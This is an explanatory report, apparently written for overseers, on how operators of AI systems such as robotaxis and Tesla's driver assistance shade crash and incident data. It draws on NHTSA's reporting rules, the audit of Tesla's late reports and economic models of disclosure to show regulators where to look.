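# How operators shade the safety and performance data used to oversee AI

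## Which safety data come from operators, and how overseers use them

An operator is an organisation that runs an AI system in the field, such as a robotaxi company or a hospital that uses software to warn staff about deteriorating patients. The developer is the organisation that built the system, and sometimes one company is both. An overseer is anyone who uses data about the system to judge it, such as a regulator, a laboratory's safety team or an outside evaluator. After a system is released, overseers depend largely on field data, which are records of how it behaves in real use, and the operator collects most of them.

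Operators supply safety data because they own the equipment and hold its logs, video and count of uses. The count of uses, or exposure, matters as much as the number of incidents, since twelve crashes in 100,000 miles is a far worse record than twelve in ten million. In the United States, the federal road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), requires named companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving under its Standing General Order 2021-01 (the "General Order"). According to the agency's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, it had few timely sources of crash notices before 2021, and these varied by manufacturer. Companies still don't have to tell the agency how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles travel.

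Tests before release cannot replace data from operators. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, point out that real use brings attacks, unplanned uses and new behaviours that testers did not foresee. The European Union's AI Act, which calls the operator a "deployer" and the developer a "provider", therefore puts duties on both. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers of high-risk systems must monitor them, keep the logs they control for at least six months, and report a serious incident to the provider first and then to the authorities. These high-risk rules start to apply in December 2027, and in August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025).

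AI laboratories also depend on operators' reports. A business that builds a laboratory's model into its own product becomes the operator, and the laboratory may learn of a failure only if that business reports it. In spring 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, complained that it had become forgetful and less capable. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Anthropic traced the complaints to three changes it had made. One was meant to clear the model's earlier reasoning once, after a session had been idle for an hour. Because of a bug, it kept clearing the reasoning at every later turn. The change had passed code review, several layers of testing and use by Anthropic's own staff. The company's internal use and evaluations did not reproduce the faults at first, and it credited users' reports with making the repair possible.

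Privacy rules further limit what a laboratory can see. In an account of an earlier set of bugs, quoted by Willison (2025), Anthropic explained that its own controls limit engineers' access to conversations that users have not reported. Anthropic also agrees with some business customers not to store their inputs or outputs, except to meet legal duties or combat misuse. Under a system OpenAI has designed for such customers, the company sees only the category and severity of a safety alert unless the customer chooses to share the content. Willing (2026) reported in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that Anthropic tried compulsory retention for its most capable models but backed away after businesses objected. The objection was fair, since sensitive information passes through these models, but without retention the customer may hold the only full record of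 a failure.

### What overseers do with the data

NHTSA treats crash reports as an early warning. In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), it estimates that it will receive 9,574 reports a year from about 110 companies. Staff compare them with police reports, news stories and consumer complaints, pick out the crashes that deserve more attention, and ask the company for details. NHTSA cautions that it did not design the programme to compare technologies like for like. Some commenters wanted the reports to be independently verified. The agency declined, saying that verification would slow the reports down and that NHTSA has other sources.

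The investigation of Tesla's Autopilot by the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) illustrates how much such work relies on company records. Autopilot is a Level 2 driver assistance system, which steers and controls speed while a human driver must keep watching. Private owners drive the cars, but only the manufacturer can gather data from the whole fleet, so overseers look to it as they would to an operator. According to the agency's closing summary, *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), investigators started with 956 reported crashes. They set aside 489 because the data were insufficient, another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was not in use, or the crash was otherwise unrelated. In the other 467, they saw a pattern of inattentive drivers and weak safeguards against inattention. Tesla filed a recall in December 2023 after several conversations with the agency.

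A companion document, NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), describes how investigators analyzed the crashes. They studied video, event recorders and data logs in depth for 446 of them. For the later 510, they relied mainly on Tesla's written narratives and had video and logs for only some. With the more detailed records, investigators could measure how long the hazard had been in view before impact in 109 frontal collisions. In 59 of those, it had been visible for five seconds or more, ample time for an attentive driver to respond. By contrast, they classed 131 crashes, four of them fatal, as indeterminate.

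### From an event to a decision

A hypothetical incident shows where information can be lost. On a wet night, a driverless taxi pulls away from the kerb, and its front corner touches the back wheel of a passing bicycle. The rider falls, gets up, waves the car on and cycles home. The next morning her wrist is swollen, and a hospital finds a fracture.

**Detection.** Someone at the company has to notice the contact, which was light and set off no airbag. If the car's software flags only hard impacts, nobody opens the video, and the company eventually deletes it. Automatic detection also misses many incidents in other settings. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents.

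**Internal classification.** Suppose a passenger in a self-driving car reports a jolt, and an analyst has to decide whether the footage shows the car hitting a cyclist, a cyclist falling nearby, or a near miss. The operator reports a strike to the regulator but not a near miss, and an honest analyst could choose either if the footage was shot at night in the rain.

**Report.** She settles on a strike, and a colleague writes that the rider left the scene with no reported injury, which is true at the time. The company may never learn of the fracture. NHTSA requires companies to update a report when they receive new information, but not to look for it.

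The published dataset has less detail than the reports NHTSA receives. Companies may ask the agency to keep three fields confidential: the version of the automation, whether the car was within the conditions it was designed for, and the narrative. The agency shortens the date to month and year, and entries come with no mileage.

Nobody at the company has lied, but the record no longer shows the broken wrist. A regulator's analyst therefore sees one minor contact among thousands of reports and moves on, and a researcher counting injury crashes leaves this one out.

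Losses multiply across these five steps. If nine in ten incidents survived each step, only 59% would remain at the end (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). A count can also fall while safety stays the same. If an operator began detecting half as many incidents as before, it would appear to outsiders that incidents had halved.

### Six forms of shading

Shading means making data look better than the facts justify. It includes lying, but operators seldom need to lie because they have some choice at every step in the chain. The table lists the six forms of shading, using the bicycle incident as the example.

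| Form | What the operator does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | Leaves out an incident, or a fact that changes its meaning | Reports a "minor contact" and does not mention that the rider fell |
| Delay | Reports later than it could, when the information matters less | Holds the report until the city has renewed its permit |
| Withholding | Keeps back information it has, from the public or from the overseer | Has the narrative blacked out as confidential business information, material that competitors could use |
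| Favourable classification | Picks the category that counts least against it | Logs the strike as a near miss |
| Unfair comparison | Sets its figures beside a baseline that flatters them | Compares its crash rate on quiet streets with that of human drivers on all roads |
| Not measuring | Chooses not to collect data that would reveal incidents | Saves video only after hard impacts, knowing that bicycles rarely cause one |

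Several of these practices can be lawful, and there is often a decent argument for withholding data. Consumer Reports, in *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*, accepts that some technical details are trade secrets but argues that companies should rarely, if ever, be able to hide how a crash on a public road happened. NHTSA answers that federal law requires it to protect confidential business information, and that it has already limited what companies may claim as confidential. The agency still receives the crash narrative, so redaction most harms researchers, journalists and state officials, who have only the public file.

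### Shading, ignorance and poor equipment

A gap in the data counts as shading only if someone at the operator knew what was missing or arranged not to know. Gaps can also occur because nobody told the operator about an incident or because its equipment failed. These cases look the same from outside, so a gap does not prove shading.

Tesla's crash data illustrate the equipment problem. NHTSA found that Tesla does not learn of every crash involving Autopilot, or even every severe one. A car sends its data only if it has a mobile connection and the crash has not damaged the antenna, and Tesla largely receives data only for crashes that set off airbags or similar protective devices. Airbags deployed in 18% of the crashes that US police reported in 2021. Most of the rival manufacturers that NHTSA questioned had less information, since they relied mainly on customers to file claims. A company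 with good telemetry may therefore report more crashes than a company with poor telemetry because it learns of more, and anyone who ranks the two by raw counts will penalize the one with better telemetry.

Ford's case is harder to classify. Consumer Reports cites the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal body that investigates transport accidents, on two fatal crashes involving BlueCruise, Ford's Level 2 system. Ford already had programmes collecting data from its cars to evaluate the system, but had not designed them to transmit crash data. It learned of a death in San Antonio from a social media post two weeks after the crash, and of a crash in Philadelphia when the investigators called a month after it happened. This counts as not measuring, in the sense of the table, if Ford saw that it could detect crashes and preferred not to. The investigators established how Ford had set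 up its data collection, but not its motive. Under the rule Consumer Reports wants, the motive would not matter, because any manufacturer technically able to monitor its vehicles would have a duty to find and report crashes.

When motive does matter, the most useful fact is when the operator first had the information. In October 2025 NHTSA sent Tesla a letter, *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), about numerous reports that had arrived several months or more after the crashes. The agency asked when Tesla first received notice of each crash, which system outages and faulty communication modules might have delayed the information, and what Tesla had since changed. The duty to report runs from notice, so a report filed six months after a crash is on time if the company first heard of the crash within the week before filing. According to NHTSA, as quoted by Electrek, Tesla attributed the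 delays to a data collection problem that it said it had since fixed.

The direction of the errors is a second clue to their cause. Some companies told NHTSA that a car with only Level 2 driver assistance had an automated driving system, which does all the driving without a driver's attention. Others made the reverse mistake. Errors in both directions suggest confusion, but confusion would be a much weaker explanation if all of one company's errors favoured that company.

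### Grading the evidence

Accusations of shading vary a great deal in what stands behind them. Four steps, from strongest to weakest, are enough to sort them:

1. **Admitted or proved in court.** The operator has conceded the conduct, or a court has established it. Cruise, a robotaxi company, admitted in 2024 to filing a false report about a crash in which its car dragged a pedestrian.
2. **Found by a regulator.** An official body has examined the records and reached a conclusion, as NHTSA did about the gaps in Tesla's telemetry. The Safety Board's findings on Ford belong here too, although the Board investigates and does not regulate.
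3. **Alleged by named witnesses or researchers.** People who can be questioned, such as a former employee or a research team, have described the conduct or published an analysis that points to it, and no official body has yet confirmed it.
4. **Inferred from incentives alone.** The operator stood to gain and had the opportunity. Consumer Reports' warning that manufacturers may escape the duty to report by not collecting crash data is of this kind, as a claim about motive: it identifies an opening in the rules, and does not show that any manufacturer left crash data uncollected for that reason.

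Each grade applies to a single claim, never to a company as a whole. Tesla's late reports involve three claims. A regulator found that many of the reports came months after the crashes, which puts that claim at the second step. Tesla says a technical fault caused the delay, and NHTSA opened its audit to test that explanation. A claim that Tesla held the reports back on purpose would rest on the fourth step if the audit letter were the only evidence.

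## Working out what an operator gains by shading its data

An operator's incentive to shade its data is weak evidence that it has done so, but it helps an overseer decide which data to check first. Most of the incentive comes from three pressures: monitoring costs money, bad figures can delay approvals, and a written report can become evidence in a lawsuit.

### Budgets

Recording events requires sensors, storage and staff, and many organisations pay for very little of this. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) cites figures showing that fewer than half of organisations actively monitor the AI systems they use for accuracy, misuse and drift (changes in performance as conditions change). Among small firms, the share is 9%. Medical devices are regulated more strictly, yet only 9% of the AI tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration include a plan for surveillance after release.

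These figures don't measure shading, because a small firm with no data analyst may never have thought about monitoring. But a tight budget is also the best excuse for deliberately not measuring, because it is so often true. An overseer can test the excuse by looking at what else the operator pays to record. A robotaxi company that stores every trip in detail to plan its routes can't easily claim that it couldn't afford to record hard braking.

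### Approvals

An operator needs permission to start, to expand and sometimes to continue, and its share price may depend on getting it. The Next Web's *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (2026) reports that in October 2025 two Teslas, one in Florida and one in Arizona, stopped in live freeway lanes. Other vehicles hit them from behind, and both Tesla drivers died. Tesla's reports to NHTSA confirm that a driver assistance system was engaged and that each car was at a standstill. Tesla withheld all three fields that companies may ask to keep confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether the system was Autopilot or the more advanced Full Self-Driving. The Dutch vehicle authority approved Full Self-Driving in April 2026 and, at Tesla's request, kept its reasoning secret. Tesla still had a good deal at stake when the article appeared in September, because an EU-wide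 vote on the system was due the following month.

Tesla had a lot to lose from bad publicity that autumn, but it also seems to redact routinely, which makes the vote a weaker explanation. *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026) reports that in November Tesla answered 21 questions from NHTSA about its new Cybercab, and that the public version of the answers contained no information.

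Companies listed in the United States must also tell investors about risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,901 AI incidents with the filings of the companies that provided or deployed the systems. In half the cases, the company did not disclose that type of risk before the incident or in its next filing. Filings covered the risk type for 67% of system failures, which tend to hurt the company itself, but for only 2% of harms to society at large, such as damage to democratic processes. Companies reported fewer than 2% of the incidents. Much of this nondisclosure may be lawful, since the rule protects investors and not the people harmed, but it suggests that companies disclose little beyond threats to their own finances.

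### Liability

A candid report of what went wrong helps the engineers who have to fix it, but it helps a lawyer suing the company just as much. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that, unless the law requires documentation, developers have a perverse incentive to suppress records of danger. It cites Grimshaw v. Ford, decided on appeal in 1981, as a case the company lost after discussing risks in documents the other side could obtain.

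The best evidence on how this works comes from cybersecurity. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) draws on more than sixty interviews with lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers, regulators and others. After a breach, the victim's lawyers often hire the investigators. American law protects communications between a lawyer and a consultant who helps the lawyer advise a client, as well as documents a consultant produces in anticipation of a lawsuit. Sharing those documents with an outsider could forfeit the protection, so lawyers routinely refuse to give them to insurers, regulators or the police. They also increasingly tell investigators not to write a final report.

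*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) says there is no reason to think AI will be immune. This prediction is plausible because the same legal protections would cover an investigation of an AI failure.

### A break-even model

A simple model puts the three pressures together. Let *C* be the cost of candour, meaning everything the operator loses by reporting fully instead of shading. Let *p* be the probability that the overseer detects the shading, *F* the penalty if it does, and *T* the money value of the trust the operator then loses. An operator that cares only about money will shade when

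*C* > *p* × (*F* + *T*)

The break-even probability of detection is therefore *C* / (*F* + *T*). Below it shading pays, and above it candour is cheaper.

The following numbers are invented. A robotaxi company is waiting for permission to expand when one of its cars injures a pedestrian. A full investigation and report would take $0.2 million of staff time. It would also raise the chance of a $30 million permit delay by ten percentage points, an expected loss of $3 million, and add $0.8 million to the expected legal settlement. Full reporting would therefore cost the company $4 million. If the overseer catches the company shading its data, the fine is $1 million and the lost trust costs another $19 million in extra inspections and postponed permits. The company breaks even on shading if its chance of being caught is 4 / (1 + 19), or 20%.

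| Change to the example | Calculation | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 / (1 + 19) | 20% |
| Double the fine | 4 / (2 + 19) | 19% |
| Multiply the fine by ten | 4 / (10 + 19) | 14% |
| Halve the cost of candour | 2 / (1 + 19) | 10% |
| Remove the loss of trust | 4 / 1 | None: shading always pays |

In this example, the fine does little to deter the company from shading its data. Nearly all the deterrence comes from its fear of losing the regulator's trust. Halving the cost of candour would deter shading more than making the fine ten times larger, but most of that cost is the risk of a permit delay. Keeping safety reports out of court would save at most $0.8 million and lower the break-even probability only to 16%. Different numbers could change this ranking, and nobody outside the company knows the real ones.

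Detection is also harder than a single symbol suggests, because the overseer has to hear of the incident from another source, notice that the operator's account doesn't match, and be able to prove it. If each step has a 50% chance of success, the probability of detection is 12.5%, and the operator gains by shading its data. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) uses the same idea in a formal model of AI vendors, in which the pressure from a reporting duty depends on the strength of enforcement multiplied by the probability that an incident reaches the regulator in usable form. A duty with a narrow scope or weak follow-up therefore adds little pressure, even if its wording is strict.

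Shading is easier to deter if an operator that is caught also loses whatever it gained. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) uses a condition of this kind for parties that misreport. If honest and misleading reports cost the same to prepare, the break-even probability of detection becomes the gain divided by the gain plus the loss. With the invented numbers, that is 4 / (4 + 20), or about 17%.

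Raising the damages a company must pay for hiding bad news can reduce disclosure. *Optimal Disclosure Decisions When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure* (Dye, 2015) models a seller who hides bad news about an asset and, if caught, pays the buyer a multiple of the overpayment. The gain from hiding and the expected damages both grow in proportion to the overpayment. If the seller keeps the original price, it therefore profits from hiding whenever the asset would sell for more without disclosure, provided the probability of detection times the multiple is below one. With a 10% chance of detection, that condition holds for any multiple below ten. Over a wide range of cases, a higher multiple makes the seller disclose less often, because buyers who expect compensation will pay more for an asset whose seller stays silent. A fine would not have that effect, since the money does not go to the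 buyer.

The single-incident example also makes operators look easier to deter than they are. Suppose the company has ten such incidents and the overseer has an independent 25% chance of detecting each one, which is above break-even. Reporting all ten would cost about $30 million, made up of $10 million in staff time and settlements and nearly $20 million in expected losses from a permit delay, which can happen only once. Hiding all ten would cost $2.5 million in expected fines and about $18 million in expected lost trust, which can also be lost only once. Hiding is now roughly $9 million cheaper. This assumes that a regulator who uncovers ten hidden crashes is no angrier than one who uncovers a single crash. If the loss of trust on discovery were 50% larger, the two options would cost about the same.

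### Why silence does not always count against the operator

The model assumes that silence hurts an operator only if somebody catches it. Two papers from 1981 argue that silence itself hurts whoever stays silent. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller of boxes that hold up to 100 apples. The seller can't lie, because buyers can count the apples later. If the label promises at least six apples, buyers should conclude that there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have promised seven. By the same reasoning, they should conclude that a box with no label is empty. The seller therefore does best to state the true number.

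Milgrom reaches the same result in *Good News and Bad News* for a salesman who can conceal data but not falsify it. The buyer assumes that anything withheld is unfavourable, so the salesman discloses everything. Milgrom suggests that such games can also model regulatory decisions.

Suppose five operators have one, two, three, four and five crashes per million miles. If they all stay silent, a regulator will assume each has the average rate of three. The operators at one and two have lower rates than that, so they publish them. The average among the silent operators is now four, so the operator at three publishes too. That raises the average to 4.5, so the operator at four publishes. Only the operator at five is still silent, and the regulator can infer its rate. Economists call this unravelling. If it worked reliably, overseers would need rules against lying but hardly any reporting rules.

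An operator can gain by withholding poor results if its audience isn't suspicious enough of silence, and people often aren't. *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015) tested this with 324 people over 45 rounds. A sender saw a secret number from one to five and chose whether to reveal it. A receiver then guessed the number, earning more for a close guess, while the sender earned more when the guess was high. About 95% of senders with a four or five revealed it. In theory, everyone with a two should also reveal it, but most hid it and benefited, because receivers guessed too high when they saw nothing. Play reached full disclosure only in the version where participants learned the true number after every round. General statistics about who disclosed, given late in some sessions, did not have the same effect. Overseers are usually closer to having only general statistics,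 since they seldom learn what a particular silence concealed.

Even a perfectly suspicious overseer can't be sure that silence means bad news if it can't tell whether the data exist. Milgrom's proof assumes that the buyer can check the claim "I have reported everything I know", and doesn't settle what happens when the buyer can't. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information whose release would not affect their firms' future earnings. Dye's explanation in the 2015 paper is that sellers sometimes have no information and can't prove it. A seller with bad news can then keep quiet and pass for a seller with no information.

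If five more operators join the crash example, with the same spread of rates but no working measurement, they stay silent because they have nothing to publish. Among the five that do measure, those at one, two and three still publish, but those at four and five now stay silent too. The seven silent operators have 24 crashes between them, an average of about 3.4 per million miles, so the operators at four and five look better than they are and the unravelling stops. Even an entirely rational regulator that knows all these proportions cannot tell which two of the seven are hiding something.

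This gives operators a reason not to measure. An operator that suspects it has a poor record can avoid finding out, and it will look like an average member of the silent group. A duty to disclose can strengthen this incentive if it covers only what the operator knows. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) models a firm deciding whether to pay for a test of its product. Under voluntary disclosure, the firm can withhold a bad result, so testing carries little risk. Under mandatory disclosure, it has to publish whatever it finds, so the test is worth less to the firm and fewer firms pay for one. Some still do because the information remains useful to them. Either rule can be better for society, depending on how much testing the duty discourages.

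Polinsky and Shavell add that the drawback would disappear if the government could perfectly regulate what firms must find out, but regulators don't know enough to do that. For example, Polinsky and Shavell note that American rules require bicycle manufacturers to test brakes for a 150-pound rider, but not for a heavier one. Even a rough duty to measure would reduce the drawback. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) argues on ethical grounds that developers of AI assistants should have such a duty. Some harms build up slowly across many conversations, and only the developer can see the pattern, so the paper treats failing to know about them as a violation in itself.

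### Who decides inside the organisation

The model also treats the operator as one person. In practice several people shape the record, and they have different things to lose.

Engineers tend to write things down because they need detailed records to find faults, but lawyers worry about who will read those records later. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* quotes legal advice about an engineer who notices a possible liability in a design and emails a supervisor, thinking this helps the company. The email may later count against the company in court. In the breach investigations that Schwarcz and colleagues studied, lawyers frequently told technical experts not to recommend improvements and restricted who inside the client company could see their findings. One investigator complained of dealing with a corporate real estate lawyer who did not understand the technical standards at issue.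 These restrictions may protect the client in court, but the client learns less about how to prevent the next breach.

Executives answer for the permit and the share price, and they may leave the company before any loss from shading arrives. A permit decision may come this quarter, while detection may take years. Suppose an executive values the company's $4 million gain in full but expects only a 50% chance of still being there when the loss arrives. The executive then gives the loss half as much weight, which raises their personal break-even probability from 20% to 40%.

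Front-line staff, such as remote assistants for robotaxis or nurses using an alert system, are often the first to know about a problem. Reporting it takes time and may invite blame, while the company pays any fine. If staff say nothing, everyone above them can honestly say they didn't know. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) suggests that reporting systems may work better where the people reporting share an interest in the problem coming to light, or where safe harbours protect them. A nurse has such an interest when a faulty alert endangers patients, but less of one when the report would reveal that she ignored the alert.

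An operator's data can be shaded without any one person deciding to shade it. A finance manager turns down better sensors, a lawyer shortens an incident narrative, and an executive asks for a more favorable comparison, each for a respectable reason. An overseer who wants to know which of these pressures shaped a report should ask for the first internal record of the event as well as the version the lawyers approved.

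### What pushes operators towards candour

Concern for reputation pushes companies to improve once outsiders can see their records. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research showing that injuries at US mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings. They also cite a study in which AI providers narrowed their systems' error gaps after an independent audit made the gaps public. In both cases, though, someone forced the information into the open. Until that happens, a company that cares about its reputation has reason both to improve its record and to hide it.

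Disclosing AI risks early may at least cost companies less than executives fear. Allmendinger and colleagues cite a finding by Jiang and colleagues that share prices react less to an AI incident when the company had already disclosed that kind of risk.

An operator that deals with a regulator repeatedly has more to lose if it is caught. NHTSA's estimates work out at about 87 crash reports a year from each company, so a company that loses the agency's trust over one report can expect closer scrutiny of the rest. But a long relationship can also discourage openness. Jin and colleagues describe work by Grubb on firms that hold back even good news, because publishing it now would make silence harder to explain when the news turns bad. An operator that has never published monthly figures, for example, doesn't have to explain a missing month. Fear of lawsuits can have a similar effect. Marinovic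 and Varas find in *No news is good news* that liability for concealing bad news crowds out disclosures of good news, although they conclude that a stricter legal environment may still be an efficient way to get more information released.

Insurers need incident data to set prices, so they should have reason to help the overseer obtain it. But in cybersecurity, insurers brought lawyers in early to keep legal costs down, and the lawyers then withheld written findings from the insurers themselves. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues that insurers will need legal incentives to investigate thoroughly and share what they learn. It also proposes a government database that accepts anonymised reports, so that reporting is the easiest option for a company and doesn't put its reputation at risk.

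Rivals that publish more may do the most to restore the argument that silence is bad news. Grossman considers the argument fairly obvious in a market that new firms can enter freely, because good sellers will disclose to set themselves apart. A rival's figures also show that measurement is possible at a bearable cost. In the example with ten operators, the two worst performers could hide only because five others had no data. If a competitor with similar cars publishes its crashes and mileage every quarter, the regulator has good reason to suspect that the silent companies could do the same.

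## Checking whether crashes were reported, and on time

A crash can be missing from NHTSA's public files because the company broke the rules, because it never heard of the crash, or because the rules didn't cover it. To tell these apart, a reader needs to know what the General Order requires and what NHTSA dropped from it in June 2025.

### Who must report, and when

The order binds only the companies it names, currently 106 by NHTSA's count. They make vehicles or their driving systems, or operate vehicles with automated driving systems. Private owners have no duties under it. The current rules are in NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which took effect on 16 June 2025 and runs until April 2028. Mondaq's *NHTSA to propose rule codifying crash reporting requirements* expected a proposal for a permanent rule in November 2025, but in May 2026 the agency was still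 planning one.

A company has to report when four conditions hold. One is that there was a crash, meaning any physical impact that causes or allegedly causes damage, injury or death. A vehicle can be involved in a crash without touching anything. If a robotaxi brakes so sharply that a van swerves into a lamp post, the robotaxi's operator may have a crash to report.

For a crash to be reportable, the driving system must also have been engaged between 30 seconds before the crash and the end of it. Failed attempts to switch it on count too. NHTSA chose 30 seconds, in which a car at 65 miles an hour travels more than half a mile, to allow for the handover between car and driver and for drivers who are confused about whether they or the car is in control. Because of this window, a company can't leave out a crash on the grounds that the system switched itself off just before impact.

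The company must also have notice of the crash. NHTSA defines notice as information from any source and in any form, verified or not, including data sent by the car, a news story, a customer's complaint or a lawsuit. Suppose a driver sues, alleging that her car was steering itself when it hit a tree and put her in hospital, but the company's logs indicate that she had switched the system off a minute earlier. The company still has to report the crash, because the deadline runs from the allegation. The one exception is a crash the company knows about only from another company's report, if it has nothing to add.

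The last condition is severity, and here the two kinds of system differ.

| Result of the crash | Automated driving system | Level 2 driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Death, transport to hospital for treatment, airbag deployment, or a strike on a pedestrian, cyclist or other person outside a car | Within five days of notice | Within five days of notice |
| A vehicle towed away, with none of the above | Within five days of notice | No report |
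| Property damage likely to exceed $1,000 | By the 15th of the month after notice | No report |
| Lesser damage, where the automated vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved | By the 15th of the month after notice | No report |
| Lesser damage, where another vehicle hit the automated one | No report | No report |

The five-day rule applies no matter who is hurt or which vehicle's airbags deploy. The days are calendar days, with no extension for weekends. The company estimates the damage itself, but its estimate usually matters only when another vehicle hit the automated one, because the company must report other minor crashes anyway. An operator that wanted fewer reports could therefore give low damage estimates for dented rear bumpers.

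### What NHTSA dropped in June 2025

An earlier version of the order, described in Buchalter's *NHTSAs Reporting Requirements re ADAS ADS Technologies* (2023), gave companies one day from notice to report a serious crash and required them to update the report ten days after notice. The third amendment ended the one-day deadline and the scheduled updates. Companies now revise a five-day report only when they receive materially new information about certain fields, such as injury severity or whether the system was engaged. The amendment also ended the duty to report Level 2 crashes in which a tow-away was the only serious consequence, and excused operators of automated vehicles from reporting minor damage when another vehicle hit theirs.

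NHTSA wanted to focus on the kinds of report that had most often informed its investigations. After reading thousands of reports, it concluded that "fender benders" seldom gave it anything to act on. It expects the amendment to help cut the industry's annual paperwork from 31,319 hours to 19,208. It acknowledges that an automated car can contribute to a crash while standing still, but points out that companies must still report the serious cases.

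Consumer Reports had lobbied to save the programme, but its *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* (2025) called the amendment a "major missed opportunity" because it did nothing about companies that under-report. The European Transport Safety Council objected to both the longer deadline and the removal of Level 2 tow-aways from the reporting requirement. But its *US weakens crash reporting requirements* (2025) concedes that the American rules are still stronger than those in the EU, which had no such reporting duty for the Level 2 systems then on its market.

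NHTSA's argument is reasonable for an agency deciding which crashes to investigate, but less helpful to anyone using the data to judge whether a system is getting safer. Serious crashes are rare, so their numbers vary a lot from month to month. Milder crashes are more common and would show a trend sooner. The amendment also creates a break in the data, so a fall in Level 2 reports between spring and autumn 2025 could reflect safer driving or only the missing tow-away crashes. A reader can check by removing the crashes from before June 2025 that would no longer qualify for reporting.

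A less noticed change ended the monthly reports that companies used to file even when they had nothing new to report. Those reports gave the overseer a statement it could later hold against a company that had concealed a crash. Now a company with no crashes and a company that has failed to report one both file nothing, so the absence of a report is harder to interpret.

### The audit of Tesla's late reports

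NHTSA opened its audit of Tesla's late crash reports on 19 August 2025 (NHTSA, *Compliance with Standing General Order 2021-01 Reporting Requirements*, 2025). For most of the crashes, the rules then in force required Tesla to report within one or five days of receiving notice. Tesla had filed many of the reports in a single batch and the others on a rolling basis (NHTSA, 2025).

The October 2025 letter to Tesla lists 123 reports as potentially late. It also gives some support to Tesla's explanation that a data collection fault, since fixed, had caused the delays. NHTSA understood that Tesla had found certain data sources were not identifying crashes as intended, and had then begun searching its older data for crashes it should have reported. Such a search would produce a batch of old crashes.

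Even so, a "data collection" fault could mean two different things. If a car's communication module failed, the data never reached Tesla, which had no notice until it heard of the crash some other way. If the data reached Tesla's servers but its software failed to pick out the crash, the deadline had already started. Notice includes electronic information and vehicle reports, so on a plain reading the deadline ran from the day the data arrived, even if no employee had looked at them. In that case the reports were late, even if no one intended them to be.

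NHTSA's questions about outages and faulty modules cover both possibilities, since they extend to failures of the software that searches Tesla's database. The agency also asked about the source Tesla had named for each crash. For reports that gave the source as "Other: Internal Data Process Review", NHTSA wanted to know what employees had done to find the crashes and when the first employee was told. Other listed sources included a data privacy request, an employee's spoken report and the National Transportation Safety Board.

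In a first version of the letter, dated 25 September, NHTSA wrote that it had received allegations of unreported crashes that customers had told Tesla about. It asked Tesla to list every reportable crash since August 2021 that it knew of from such claims and had not reported. NHTSA dropped this request from the October version. It asked instead how Tesla handles complaints and lawsuits that its own data don't support, and why it had not reported a crash that the agency had read about in the news, in which four people died. It also asked whether Tesla had finished searching its older data and whether any other sources might be incomplete. These questions are useful, but the list would have come closer to measuring how many crashes were missing.

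Tesla's answers were due on 21 November 2025. As far as public records show, a year later NHTSA had neither closed the audit nor imposed a fine. The maximum fine is $27,874 per violation per day, capped at about $139 million for a related series of violations. If the agency treated all 123 reports as violations in one series, the fine would reach that cap after 41 days and further delay would not increase it.

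### Possible under-reporting of Full Self-Driving crashes

Another NHTSA investigation found a reason why some Tesla crashes may never have been reported. It concerns whether Full Self-Driving, also a Level 2 system, detects when glare or poor visibility has impaired its cameras. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (NHTSA, March 2026) moved the case to a more detailed stage. Tesla had told investigators that limits in its internal data and labelling prevented it from consistently identifying crashes that involved the system. NHTSA believes this "could have led to under-reporting" during parts of the period it studied.

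The limits are well established because Tesla described them. The under-reporting is NHTSA's inference, and the agency doesn't estimate how many crashes are missing. Its case summary covers nine crashes and gives General Order report numbers for seven. Information on the other two came from Tesla, and NHTSA doesn't say whether Tesla should have reported them under the order.

The same document shows how a late report can delay a safety fix. A fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023, and Tesla reported it on 27 June 2024, 212 days later. The next day, Tesla began developing an update to the software that detects impaired visibility. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. NHTSA opened its investigation that October, prompted by General Order reports. The document does not state when Tesla first had notice of the death, so the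 report may have been on time under the rules. But NHTSA's early-warning system had no report of the crash from Tesla for seven months, and if Tesla's engineers didn't know about it either, work on the update started seven months later than it could have. One of the seven report numbers, 13781-7181, is also on the audit's list of potentially late reports.

### Why better telemetry produces more reports

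Tesla accounts for about 85% of all Level 2 reports, or nearly 4,000 crashes, according to *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* (Lambert, 2026). A year earlier, heise online's *US authority investigates* put Tesla's share at 2,308 of more than 2,600. Tesla has a very large fleet of cars with driver assistance, and its cars can report many of their own crashes, which could help explain its high share.

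Rivals that depend on their customers to report crashes may also not learn that the driver-assistance system was involved. NHTSA warns that many Level 2 cars record little about whether the system was on, and the owner may not mention that the car was steering itself.

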